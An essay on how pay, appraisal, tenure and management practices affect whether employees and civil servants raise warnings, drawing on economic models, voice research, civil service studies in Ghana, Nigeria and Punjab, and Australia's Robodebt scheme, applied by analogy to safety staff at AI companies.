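When an employer cancels a project because of a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so the employer loses its best evidence of how hard the employee worked. Paying for warnings also partly protects people who did very little from the consequences. In the following invented example, projects come in three kinds, and hard work makes the good kind more common.

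| Kind of project | Chance of success | Share of projects after hard work | Share after little work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Doubtful | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Promising | 80% | 60% | 30% |

If the employer never cancels anything and pays a bonus of 100 for success, an employee who works hard can expect 54 (0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 80), and one who doesn't can expect 30. Hard work raises her expected bonus by 24, which we can suppose is just enough to make her work hard.

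Now the employer decides to stop all hopeless and doubtful projects. It must pay 20 for a warning about a doubtful project and the same for a hopeless one, because an employee with a hopeless project can call it doubtful. Hard work now earns the employee 56 and little work earns her 38. The difference has shrunk to 18, so she works less. To restore the difference to 24, the employer must raise the bonus to about 133 and the payment for warnings to about 27, which increases the average pay bill from 54 to about 75.

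The employer could instead promise to stop only the hopeless projects. It would then need to pay almost nothing extra for warnings, so total pay would stay at about 54. If 30% of projects are doubtful and each loses 30 on average before pay, letting them run costs an average of 9. The employer saves about 21 in pay, so it gains about 12 overall by promising to ignore some bad news. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that, in their model, an employer who wants hard work does better to let at least some loss-making projects finish.

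An employer that can't credibly make such a promise may do better not to ask for warnings. A chief executive who expects an investigation could be in this position, because he can hardly promise to ignore written warnings.

None of this justifies releasing a doubtful AI model. Levitt and Snyder's employer bears the whole loss from a bad project, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. An evaluation lead also doesn't build the model, so the company has less need to tie her pay to its success. Levitt and Snyder make a similar point about independent auditors, who have no reason to hide bad news they didn't cause, unless they later realise they missed something. An evaluation lead would be in the same position if her team had passed the previous model and then found a fault it had missed. If much of her wealth depends on the launch, she also has the same reason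 as the builders to keep quiet.

Some warnings cost the employer nothing extra because it can respond without cancelling the project. For example, it might license another company's technology in case its own fails. The project still runs to the end, so the outcome still shows how well the employee worked. The right pay can also encourage employees to act on their concerns as well as report them. Levitt and Snyder show that the employer can let the employee decide whether to cancel if it sets the payments for success, cancellation and failure correctly. This helps when her warning is only a vague impression that no contract could describe.

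In this model the employee receives bad news without searching for it, but a safety team has to look for it. Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, study an employee who divides his time between looking for proof that a project works and proof that it doesn't, and who earns a wage while the project continues. If bad news pays less than keeping the job, he looks for proof of success. He looks for flaws only when the employer is about to give up, because finding none persuades the employer to continue for longer. The employer's best policy is either to pay nothing for bad news or to pay exactly as much as for good news. Equal pay can be worthwhile when a project looks promising at the start, because the employer then expects bad news to be rare. By that logic, an AI company may gain most from rewarding the search for flaws in the models it is most confident about.

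### The odds for one safety lead

Management researchers Ethan Burris and Jim Detert call the way people weigh the risks of speaking up against the likely benefits "voice calculus", according to Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023). People can decide that the risks outweigh the benefits even if they are unlikely to be fired.

A hypothetical safety lead has $2 million in unvested shares. She thinks escalating a concern carries a 5% risk of being dismissed and losing them, which is an expected loss of $100,000. There is a 20% chance that the concern is right and, if it is, a 30% chance that escalating it gets the problem fixed. A fix would prevent a scandal that would cut the value of her shares by $400,000. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × $400,000, or $24,000, so escalating would leave her $76,000 worse off on average.

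| Risk of dismissal | Expected loss | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $24,000 | +$4,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $24,000 | −$76,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $24,000 | −$176,000 |

Raising the concern stops being worthwhile for her once the risk of retaliation exceeds 1.2%. She would find it very hard to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, so a rumour about how the company treated somebody else could decide whether she speaks up.

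A sense of duty can make up the difference. If she values speaking up for its own sake, it must be worth at least $76,000 to her at a 5% risk of dismissal and $176,000 at a 10% risk. If she only cares about preventing harm, she must value a prevented accident at about $1.3 million at the 5% risk or $2.9 million at the 10% risk, because her warning has just a 6% chance of preventing one. Someone who believes that lives are at stake may well value it at more than that, and so may still speak up. But if she has only an early hint of a problem, with a 2% chance of being right, the figure at the 5% risk rises to about $16 million. Pay of this kind is therefore most likely to discourage staff from reporting weak early signs, which a safety team particularly needs to hear about.

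Staying silent can also get her dismissed. Suppose that, if the concern is right, there is a one-in-four chance that an investigation later shows she knew and the company dismisses her for it. Silence then also carries a 5% risk of dismissal, and escalating is worth $24,000 more to her. Pressure from regulators and the press can therefore make escalating the better choice, provided she expects people who kept quiet to be blamed.

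The sum also leaves out milder penalties, which are probably more common than dismissal. If escalating gave her a one-in-three chance of a poor rating that cost her a $60,000 share grant, she would lose another $20,000 on average. So it matters whether managers really give lower ratings to people who speak up.

### How managers rate people who challenge them

Many employees expect their boss to mark them down for bringing bad news. Detert found that only 51% of employees at one very large multinational felt safe speaking up most of the time, according to UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009). *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) used a set of studies to test whether such fears were justified. It distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change existing policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them.

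The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the three studies. In the first, Burris used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. Employees who used supportive voice got better ratings, while those who used challenging voice were more likely to get poor ones. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager, read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice, and rated him. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt his ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department for a small chain of bookshops. Members who used challenging voice again tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

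These results support the direction of the safety lead's calculation but not her figure of 5%, because a lower questionnaire score doesn't convert into a probability of dismissal. Burris also compared challengers with supporters, whereas an employee deciding whether to escalate a concern wants to know how she would fare compared with saying nothing.

In two more recent studies, leaders saw employees who spoke up in a challenging way as a threat and were less willing to empower them. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes the research, by Troy Smith and colleagues. They surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. They also ran an experiment in which 528 US adults imagined themselves as a corporate leader. It randomly varied whether the employee in the story spoke up in a challenging or supportive way, how much he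 did so and how much he helped the leader. The studies measured empowerment rather than ratings, but a safety employee needs some independence to do her job, so losing it would also be a serious penalty.

The penalty disappeared for employees who helped their leader a great deal, for example by taking on work when he was overloaded. Bradley Kirkman, one of the researchers, advises employees to be helpful so that they can raise concerns without fear of blowback. One drawback for safety staff is that an evaluation lead who spends her evenings helping the head of product meet his launch date may come to want the launch as much as he does.

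MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win*, citing Burris, notes that leaders can feel especially threatened when a proposed change concerns something they helped create. A chief executive who chose and announced the launch date would be a clear case.

### Do poor performers complain more?

The restaurant results have another possible explanation. Employees who do their jobs badly may have more to complain about, or may criticise the rules to excuse their own results. Low ratings from their managers would then be accurate, and an excellent employee could speak up without penalty.

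The experiments answer much of this objection. In Smith's experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the description each participant read, so the employee's real performance could not have caused his criticism. Participants still held the criticism against him. Burris's experiment also counts against the objection, but it had only 45 participants. The team exercise is less conclusive if the weaker members were also the ones who criticised the plan.

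The experiments show that a challenge can lower a rating by itself, but the participants read about a stranger and knew little about him except what he said. A manager who has worked with an employee for years may know that her last three warnings were correct, so the penalty could be much smaller for someone with a good record. It could also be larger, because a manager, unlike a participant, has his own bonus and reputation to lose.

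### Why warnings fare worse than suggestions

Burris et al. (2022) describe two conflicting lines of research on speaking up at work. One found that employees who speak up get better subjective ratings, while the other argues that managers who feel threatened retaliate through employees' appraisals and careers. Both could be right if the effect depends on what employees say.

Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, combined many earlier studies and found that constructive voice overall had a moderate positive association with job performance. The association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how well employees did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond them, which suggests that speaking up earned little credit by itself. Employees who suggested improvements ("promotive"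 voice) tended to have higher job performance, while those who warned about harmful practices ("prohibitive" voice) tended to have lower performance.

Almost everything a safety team has to say is a warning, so this result is more relevant to it than the overall average. But the result is only an association, and part of the gap between warnings and suggestions may arise because weaker performers, or people in badly run departments, give more warnings. The experiments by Burris and Smith don't rule this out, because they compared challenge with support, and a suggestion can be just as challenging as a warning.

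*Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), the most thorough recent review, covered 238 studies from 163 articles and found that most research links speaking up ("voice") with better performance evaluations. It also found good evidence that managers feel threatened by voice in certain circumstances. The positive result is less reassuring for safety staff because the review counts suggestions as well as warnings as voice, and a 2022 study in the review found that managers are more likely to act on suggestions. Only four of the studies measured the speaker's performance objectively or through a third party, and their results were mixed.

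Escalating a concern often involves doing things that make managers feel threatened. Managers liked employees less if they skipped a level of the hierarchy to speak up, and felt more threatened when an employee raised an issue in public rather than in private. An evaluation lead who goes past her manager to the safety committee skips a level, and if the committee is large, she may also be raising the issue in public. Some of the risk depends on how she phrases the concern. A 2024 study found that managers were more likely to act on a concern when the employee phrased it as a question. But a warning phrased as a question is also easier to ignore, and a colleague who reads it later may not realise it was a warning.

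Employees and managers can also disagree about how much an employee has spoken up. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, found that employees had worse outcomes when they thought they had spoken up more than their manager thought they had. For example, the evaluation lead may believe she has raised the missing logs three times, while her manager remembers one remark in a corridor.

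Newton (2018), in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, points out that researchers usually count how often people speak up but not whether they keep raising the same issue. An employee who repeats one warning may seem to be "crying wolf", so that colleagues stop listening, or she may wear down her managers until they act. Newton developed separate measures for repeating one concern and for reporting many different ones, and tested them on 251 employees of an insurer and a factory. Safety staff do both, since they routinely look for all kinds of faults and may then have to press a single one for weeks.

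A good relationship with the boss doesn't necessarily make it easier to raise concerns. Roddel (2019) reports on research led by Charlice Hurst at the University of Notre Dame, which suggests that employees may not want to use up the goodwill they have built with a manager. They may be too pessimistic about how managers react. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that most employees in the study thought it important to frame things positively, but only about a third of managers said they preferred this. Half of the managers said they considered the speaker's strengths and weaknesses. But managers may see themselves as more open than they are, and Burris and Smith found a penalty when they looked at how people judged an employee, rather than asking those people whether they minded criticism.

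A manager who welcomes a concern can still discourage the employee from raising another. Nieberle and Fladerer describe a 2024 study in which managers responded to concerns by handing the problem to the employee who had raised it. The extra work overloaded these employees, who came to regret speaking up and did so less afterwards. An AI company could easily do this to its evaluation lead by thanking her for a warning and asking her to run two weeks of tests in the six days before launch. In another study, employees whose concerns were turned down continued to speak up if the manager explained the refusal considerately.

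All of this research treats speaking up as something employees choose to do on top of their jobs, but warning people is a large part of a safety lead's job. Her manager may therefore expect it and hold it against her less than he would against an engineer. He may also expect her to stop once she has filed her report, and see anything further as a challenge.

Hiring may reward candour more reliably than appraisal does. In a 2011 experiment that Nieberle and Fladerer include, job applicants who mentioned that they had spoken up in previous jobs got better evaluations and higher salary recommendations. An interviewer can admire an applicant for challenging her last boss without being challenged himself. A company may therefore sincerely recruit outspoken safety staff and then give them poor ratings for speaking up.

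## What makes public officials take initiative?

Rules for hiring, rating and paying civil servants differ between countries and between offices, so researchers can compare thousands of officials working under different rules. Most of this research measures whether officials get their work done. Superiors usually welcome an official who restarts a stalled drainage project without waiting for instructions, but they may resent one who warns the minister that the new drain will flood a village. A rule that encourages initiative therefore won't necessarily encourage warnings.

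### Speaking up in Ghana's civil service

Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019), in *Innovation, Voice and Hierarchy in the Public Sector*, studied what happens when officials in Ghana speak up. The officials were on a two-week course that they must take every three years to qualify for promotion. The course included a day on productivity, and at the end each participant wrote a two-page plan to remove a real bottleneck in their own organisation. The journal version draws on 744 of these plans, by individuals and teams, and on 51 interviews.

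Most officials had useful ideas, usually modest ones. They wanted to start following procedures that existed only on paper, or to get around a practical obstacle. The biggest barrier by far was that their supervisors were hostile to ideas from their staff. This is puzzling, because nearly all supervisors said they wanted their teams to perform better.

Williams and Yecalo-Tecle compared four explanations for why supervisors in Ghana's civil service resist suggestions from their juniors. They favour a psychological one, in which the supervisor feels that such a suggestion threatens his place in the hierarchy. The other three fit the evidence less well. A supervisor might fear for his position or income, for instance if a subordinate could be promoted over him, but promotion largely follows seniority, and early promotion, though legal, almost never happens. He might worry that new ideas would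 break the rules, but many of the proposals would have put existing rules into practice. If the whole organisation disliked change, the juniors would have disliked it too.

This conclusion comes mostly from ruling out the alternatives, which is weaker than testing it directly. But it agrees with the experiments by Burris and by Smith, in which people playing a manager felt threatened by an employee who challenged them.

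The officials in Ghana had secure jobs and could expect promotion roughly on schedule, but they still found it hard to raise ideas. This suggests that an AI company couldn't get its safety staff to speak freely just by protecting their jobs and pay. However, the officials weren't fully protected. They could fail a promotion interview for poor performance, although most didn't, and a hostile supervisor can make work unpleasant without affecting pay. The study also covers junior and mid-level officials raising ideas rather than warnings. A senior safety employee has more standing than a junior official, but her warnings are usually less welcome than ideas for improving routine work.

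The course came in two formats. Some officials trained with people of the same rank from other organisations. They came back with ideas but had trouble carrying them out, because their colleagues hadn't attended and saw no reason to cooperate. Others trained with their whole team, including the manager. They needed the manager there to get anything adopted, but in his presence people chose blander topics and avoided discussing any bottleneck that might reflect badly on him.

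Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, found something similar in a field experiment in the same civil service. Plans that whole divisions wrote together tended to pass over small improvements and call for unrealistic, expensive changes across the entire civil service. The same could happen at an AI company. If the head of product attends the safety review, the staff may agree that the industry needs better testing standards without anyone mentioning that this week's launch has skipped a test.

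### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria and Ghana

There is more research on how closely managers should control officials. For *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) surveyed management practices in the organisations responsible for 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, and collected independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project had been completed. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy to use their own judgement completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed less.

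The World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* reports that project completion in Nigeria was 14% higher in public organisations one standard deviation above the average for autonomy, which is roughly the gap between a typical organisation and one that has more autonomy than five-sixths of the others. Completion was 12% lower in organisations one standard deviation above the average for performance-based management, which means collecting indicators of how projects are going, reviewing them and rewarding officials for what they achieve. The figures vary somewhat between versions of the study. Nigeria never started 38% of the projects and fully completed only 31%.

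Organisations with more autonomy also tended to have more performance-based management (the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.5), so managers don't seem to treat the two as alternatives.

Research in Ghana found the same pattern. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017), in *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness*, surveyed nearly 3,000 civil servants and checked the progress of 3,628 projects. The government had fully completed 34% of the projects and never started 21%. Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, again found that autonomy went with more completed projects, and incentives and monitoring with fewer. According to *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, the later journal article on Ghana, better-managed organisations completed more of their work overall, and only incentive and monitoring practices went with less completed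 work.

None of these studies assigned management practices at random, so project outcomes could have affected management practices rather than the other way around. A minister may send inspectors to a department because its projects are failing, and leave successful departments alone. Monitoring would then be correlated with unfinished projects even if it helped somewhat. But monitoring could also do harm, because officials who must report on indicators spend time on the reports and may neglect whatever the indicators leave out.

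These studies also measure project completion, which is a poor fit for safety work. An official who halts a bridge because the ground is unstable lowers her department's completion rate, even if her decision is wise. The evaluation lead is in the same position, because she can only take initiative by holding something back. Autonomy may well make staff more willing to act, but these studies don't show whether it makes them more willing to stop something.

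### A purchasing experiment in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, that could separate cause from effect. The 600 procurement officers in the experiment, spread across 26 districts, bought everyday supplies for public offices. To prevent waste and corruption, a monitor from another part of the government had to approve their purchases. The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority relative to the monitor, offered others bonuses for getting good value, gave a third group both and changed nothing for the rest.

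Officers with more authority paid 9% less for the same goods, with no loss of quality. The savings were larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they lowered prices where the monitor approved purchases on time.

These results fit together because an officer can't earn a bonus by haggling if the monitor approves the purchase so late that no supplier will offer a good price. When the monitor is prompt, the officer controls the outcome and has a reason to try harder. So the best way to improve performance depended on who was causing the problem, and in many offices that was the monitor.

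The experiment suggests that rewarding safety staff for finding dangerous faults will achieve little if somebody else decides whether the tests go ahead or leaves the report unread until after the launch. In that case, it would be better to let the safety team start tests without permission. The experiment is weaker evidence about warnings, because nobody in the government had a reason to be upset when the price of paper fell, whereas an evaluation lead who uses her authority to delay a launch will upset many people.

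### When the work is hard to measure

Prices are easy to compare, so the government could tell whether a procurement officer had done well. Most senior officials' work is much harder to judge. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* found that incentives and monitoring did less harm in Ghana when officials could define a task clearly in advance. It also found that autonomy helped more when it was clear afterwards whether officials had completed the task.

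For example, suppose an official splits a 40-hour week equally between answering letters and inspecting dams. Her department counts the letters but can't tell a careful inspection from a careless one. If it starts to pay her for each letter, she may spend 30 hours on letters and 10 on dams. Managers who look only at the letter count will see it rise by half and conclude that the bonus worked, even though her inspections have become half as thorough.

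The problem is worse for warnings, because the right number of them depends on how many serious faults exist, which nobody knows. Suppose two safety teams each report two serious faults in a year. The first team's models had only those two, while the second team's models had ten, so the second team missed eight. Their managers see the same number and may give both teams the same rating. Setting a target above two wouldn't fix this, since the first team would have to invent faults or relabel trivial ones as serious to meet it.

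Some parts of safety work are easier to define than others. Blavatnik School of Government's *A balancing act of management approaches* draws on the Ghana study to suggest that clearly defined outputs for individuals and teams can raise performance, although core policy work changes constantly and depends on coordinating many tasks at once. An AI company could similarly require its evaluation lead to run a fixed set of tests before each release and write a report by a certain date, but leave her to interpret odd results. It would then reward her for doing the tests properly, whatever they find.

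Many officials like their performance to affect their careers. *Civil service management in developing countries* (Meyer-Sahling, Schuster and Mikkelsen, 2018) surveyed 23,000 civil servants in ten countries in Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Those who believed that performance affected promotion, pay and dismissal were more satisfied and more committed to staying, and in some countries they were also more motivated. But formal evaluations had the opposite effect when managers set no objectives beforehand and officials thought the results made no difference to their careers.

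These findings seem to contradict those from Nigeria and Ghana because the studies measured different things. In the survey, officials reported how they felt about their work and how well they thought they did it, while Rasul and his co-authors looked at whether the work was complete. An official can be happy with a bonus system that diverts her from work on the dams. The survey answers may also reflect support for a fair system, which need not be a burdensome one. An official who sees idle colleagues promoted will want performance to matter more, but won't necessarily want more forms to fill in.

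### Hiring on merit or through connections

The same survey provides some of the broadest evidence on recruitment. In all ten countries, a sizeable minority of officials said that political connections had helped them get a job, a promotion or a pay rise. Help from personal connections was even more common. Where either kind of connection mattered, officials tended to report lower motivation, satisfaction, performance and integrity. Written examinations and public advertisements for posts usually reduced the role of connections, though not everywhere.

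Meyer-Sahling and colleagues warn that they surveyed people's perceptions at a single point in time. A frustrated official may be more likely both to believe that her colleagues were hired through friends and to say that she has lost her motivation, even if neither caused the other. In five of the countries, the researchers recruited some respondents through referrals from others, so those samples may not represent the whole civil service. Still, the pattern is harder to dismiss because it held across countries with very different politics.

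In *Perils of Politicization*, Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen (2016) studied corruption, which is a little closer to the question of whether officials stand up to their superiors. They surveyed ministry officials in Poland, Latvia, Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro. Officials heard fewer rumours of kickbacks where their organisation recruited on merit, and more where politicians controlled appointments. Civil service laws helped only where organisations properly applied them.

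A rumour is very different from a report to a superior. Fewer rumours could mean less corruption, or that people were more careful about what they said. We therefore can't tell from the study whether officials hired on merit are more likely to report wrongdoing.

But the theories behind it do bear on that question. In one, examinations select more competent and honest people, who then learn professional norms from one another. In another, which Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen take from a study of 52 countries, merit recruitment gives officials and politicians different interests. Politicians answer to voters and officials to their professional peers, so each has a reason to check the other. An official who owes her post to a minister is more likely to go along with him, and she may lose the post when he leaves office.

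The second theory suggests that an AI company should let people other than the chief executive choose the head of safety, and that a safety employee will be more independent if her reputation depends on other researchers in her field. This is an analogy, since a company has no voters, and its staff and leaders both gain when its shares rise. Their interests may therefore differ much less than those of officials and politicians, even if the company hires entirely on merit.

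Political leaders often look for people who are both well qualified and loyal, and a chief executive can do the same. He can also hire on merit and then control people's careers through promotions, transfers and duties. For example, a company might choose its head of safety through an open and rigorous competition, then have her report to the head of product. The competition would make it likely that she understood the danger, but it would not make it easier for her to report it.

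### What pay can do

In the ten-country survey, officials who were happier with their pay were more likely to want to stay in government, but satisfaction with pay wasn't directly linked to higher motivation or better performance. Pay still affected performance indirectly, because the more motivated and capable officials could more easily get better-paid jobs elsewhere, and a government that paid too little risked losing them first.

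Suppose a department has ten strong officials and ten weak ones, and a private employer offers higher salaries to six of the strong and two of the weak. If all eight leave, the share of strong officials drops from a half to a third. A pay rise that kept them would leave the department better off without making anyone work harder. Meyer-Sahling and colleagues add that higher pay may achieve little where keeping good staff isn't a problem.

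AI companies also compete for good researchers, so they have the same reason to pay their safety staff well. But the survey measured whether officials wanted to stay, and didn't measure whether those who decided to stay spoke up. People have less to fear from an angry boss when they can easily find another job, and they lose some of that security if no other employer would match their salary.

### The price of protecting officials

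Many civil services give officials tenure, which makes them hard to dismiss, so that politicians can't punish them for doing their jobs. The United States began hiring federal officials on merit under the Pendleton Act of 1883, which also aimed to reduce politicians' control over them. Reforms since 1978 have given some of that control back, and Georgia, Florida and Arizona have ended traditional protections, including tenure, for many state employees. Supporters of such changes usually argue that officials whom politicians can't punish may also ignore legitimate instructions.

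*Civil Service Reform* (Ujhelyi, 2014) presents an economic model of this trade-off. A politician chooses a policy, and an official either carries it out or does the opposite and is penalized, for example with a pay cut. Good officials want what voters want, while bad officials gain from harmful policies, perhaps because an interest group rewards them. In the simplest version, officials refuse an order whenever they would gain more from refusing than they would lose from the penalty.

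Suppose a good official values the right policy at 10, while a bad one gains 6 from the wrong policy.

| Penalty for refusing | Does a good official refuse a harmful order? | Does a bad official refuse a sound order? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No |
| 12 | No | No |

A moderate penalty for refusing works best because it deters officials who would refuse for selfish reasons but not those who would refuse on principle. This depends on Ujhelyi's assumption that good officials care more about good policy than bad officials gain from bad policy. If bad officials had more at stake, a moderate penalty would deter only the good ones.

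The model also assumes that officials know for certain which policy is right, which isn't true of the evaluation lead with 3 odd runs out of 200. If a good official is only 60% sure that an order is harmful, refusing is worth 6 to her on average and obeying is worth 4. She gains only 2 by refusing, so even the smallest penalty in the table makes her obey. A company that wants its safety staff to act on uncertain evidence therefore has to keep the penalty for refusing very small, and accept that some staff will delay launches for poor reasons.

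Ujhelyi also shows that officials who do the right thing can keep voters from recognizing a bad leader. Voters can't see what a mayor says in his office, so they judge him by what his officials do. If he asks for a contract to go to his cousin and an honest official gives it to the lowest bidder anyway, voters see a clean contract and may re-elect him. The official has prevented one corrupt deal, but the mayor can try again with another official.

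At an AI company, too, staff who take initiative can leave the board unwarned. An evaluation lead who quietly finds a technical reason to delay each dangerous launch may prevent a great deal of harm. But the board will see only that the company never releases a dangerous model, and may conclude that the chief executive is careful. It won't learn how much depended on the evaluation lead until she leaves. If she delays the launch and also tells the board why, she prevents the immediate danger and lets the board deal with its cause.

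Without tenure, an official who wants to keep her job needs the politician she serves to stay in office. Tenure protects her job if he loses, so she may even help to unseat him. A bad official can sabotage a good politician by carrying out his policies badly, while a good official can faithfully carry out a bad politician's harmful policy so that voters see the result and remove him. In the model, tenure therefore makes both kinds of official less likely to deliver good policies in the short run, and its benefits come from better politicians or a gradually improving civil service.

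Ujhelyi suggests combining tenure with support for whistleblowers, because an official could then expose a bad politician before any harm happens. He also finds that weaker political control over officials works best when politicians are bad and elections do little to discipline them, and that governments should combine it with better recruitment. By analogy, safety staff need the most protection at a company whose board rarely challenges its chief executive, and that company should hire them with particular care.

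His model also gives a reason to leave the most senior officials without tenure, as many civil services do, because these officials have the most room to pursue their own aims. But they also speak to ministers directly and know most about what has gone wrong. Without tenure, they are easier to remove for undermining the government's policies, but also for telling ministers that those policies are failing.

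## What happens to officials' candour when politicians are under pressure?

Politicians under pressure often promise savings or results by a certain date, and their officials may then discover that the plan behind the promise is unsound. Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented recent case. A royal commission, a conduct inquiry and an anti-corruption investigation all examined who doubted that the scheme was lawful and what happened to those doubts. The royal commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). We therefore know far more about what these officials did than about any dispute at an AI company.

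### How Robodebt survived the doubts about it

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, they had to show that they had reported correctly or repay some of their benefits.

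Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The system would spread her earnings evenly across the year, counting A$1,000 for each of those fortnights, and she would have to repay money unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes years later. This averaging was often wrong and didn't comply with social security law.

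Several officials saw problems before robodebt began. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, worried that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, agreed but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. David Mason, at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, said in an email that November that his side would not support the proposal.

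That month, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports no evidence that the advice reached Human Services at the time. Cameron Brown, another official who had doubts almost immediately, could have asked the government's solicitor for a further opinion. SBS reported that he told the royal commission he had thought this unnecessary, because the internal advice was so decisive that it should have ended the matter. His reasoning was sensible, but it relied on someone else to pass on the advice.

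The proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that Social Services stopped insisting on a change in the law after Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told its officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would.

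The scheme was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio, and the ministers on the committee worked mainly from the finance department's short summaries. A warning that the summary left out had almost no chance of reaching them, however clearly somebody had written it in an email four months earlier.

### What the officials thought the minister wanted

The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributes Withnell's conduct partly to an unrealistic timetable and to a more senior executive who put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the scheme. It also blames the ignorance of the branch that designed Robodebt, which knew very little social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. Some officials therefore stayed silent because they didn't understand the problem, not because they were afraid.

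The two inquiries disagree about whether Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, said he wanted to avoid changing the law. The royal commission found that he had at some point, and that this led some officials to look for a dishonest way round it. The anti-corruption investigation accepted his sworn evidence that he had not, and the officials it questioned confirmed that he hadn't said it to them. Morrison (2026) welcomed this result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

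If the later finding is right, the pressure on officials is harder to trace but no less important. They knew that the government wanted savings, which the proposal put at about A$1 billion, and that a new law would take time and might fail in parliament. They could work out for themselves which answer would be welcome, as the employee does in Prendergast's model of yes-men.

Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. This scrutiny could have brought the 2014 advice to light, but the anti-corruption investigation found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Human Services had assured her in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging, and she later discovered that this was untrue. Instead of telling the Ombudsman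 what had happened, she supported the department's claim that the scheme was lawful.

The Ombudsman also received new legal advice from 2017, which the royal commission considered wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed.

Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at Human Services, says he raised concerns that year but no action followed, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). The royal commission found that the department's chief counsel expected senior executives not to want advice that averaging was unlawful, so she held it back. It also found that when a new head of department asked about the scheme in 2018, she overstated the legal case for it because she feared exposure of her earlier silence. The anti-corruption investigation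 later cleared her of corrupt conduct. The scheme did not end until late 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of averaging broke the law.

### Did insecure jobs cause the silence?

Australian department heads, called secretaries, once had tenure. The Canberra Times' *Govt no has to prove how serious it is about restoring APS* recounts how the Hawke, Keating and Howard governments replaced it with fixed-term contracts. The prime minister can now dismiss secretaries. Pearls and Irritations' *Lack of tenure “core driver” of Robodebt disaster* calls the loss of tenure a main cause of the Robodebt scheme.

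The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was more cautious. She said she lacked the time and resources to consider wholesale reform, but she endorsed the recommendations of a 2019 review, led by David Thodey, on how governments appoint and retain secretaries. The government had also asked for appraisals of senior staff to cover behaviour as well as results. Inside Story reports that Holmes thought this did not go far enough. It adds that such appraisals had been normal for decades, which, if true, means they were not enough to prevent Robodebt.

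One weakness in the argument about tenure is that every Australian department worked under the same rules, and most did not run an unlawful debt scheme. Several officials who failed to press their doubts also ranked well below secretary, so the prime minister had no direct control over their jobs. The secretaries' insecure tenure may still have affected them, because a secretary who must please a minister will expect her deputies to do the same. But the inquiries don't measure how much difference secure tenure would have made.

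The public service's own conduct inquiry emphasised character more. It examined sixteen current and former officials and found that twelve had broken the code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission described a small number of people "lacking courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". That may be accurate, but an organisation that depends on its officials' courage will go wrong whenever the person in the relevant post has too little.

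Many of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would mean officials needed less courage to be candid. Budget proposals would have to include any legal advice and a statement of whether they needed a change in the law. Departments would have three months to finalise a draft legal opinion or record why they had not, which would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft. When a department involved in Robodebt chose its next chief counsel, the head of the government's central legal office would sit on the selection panel, giving an outsider a say. The rules on budget proposals were in force by February 2026. An AI company could similarly require each release proposal to include the safety team's latest results, even if unfinished.

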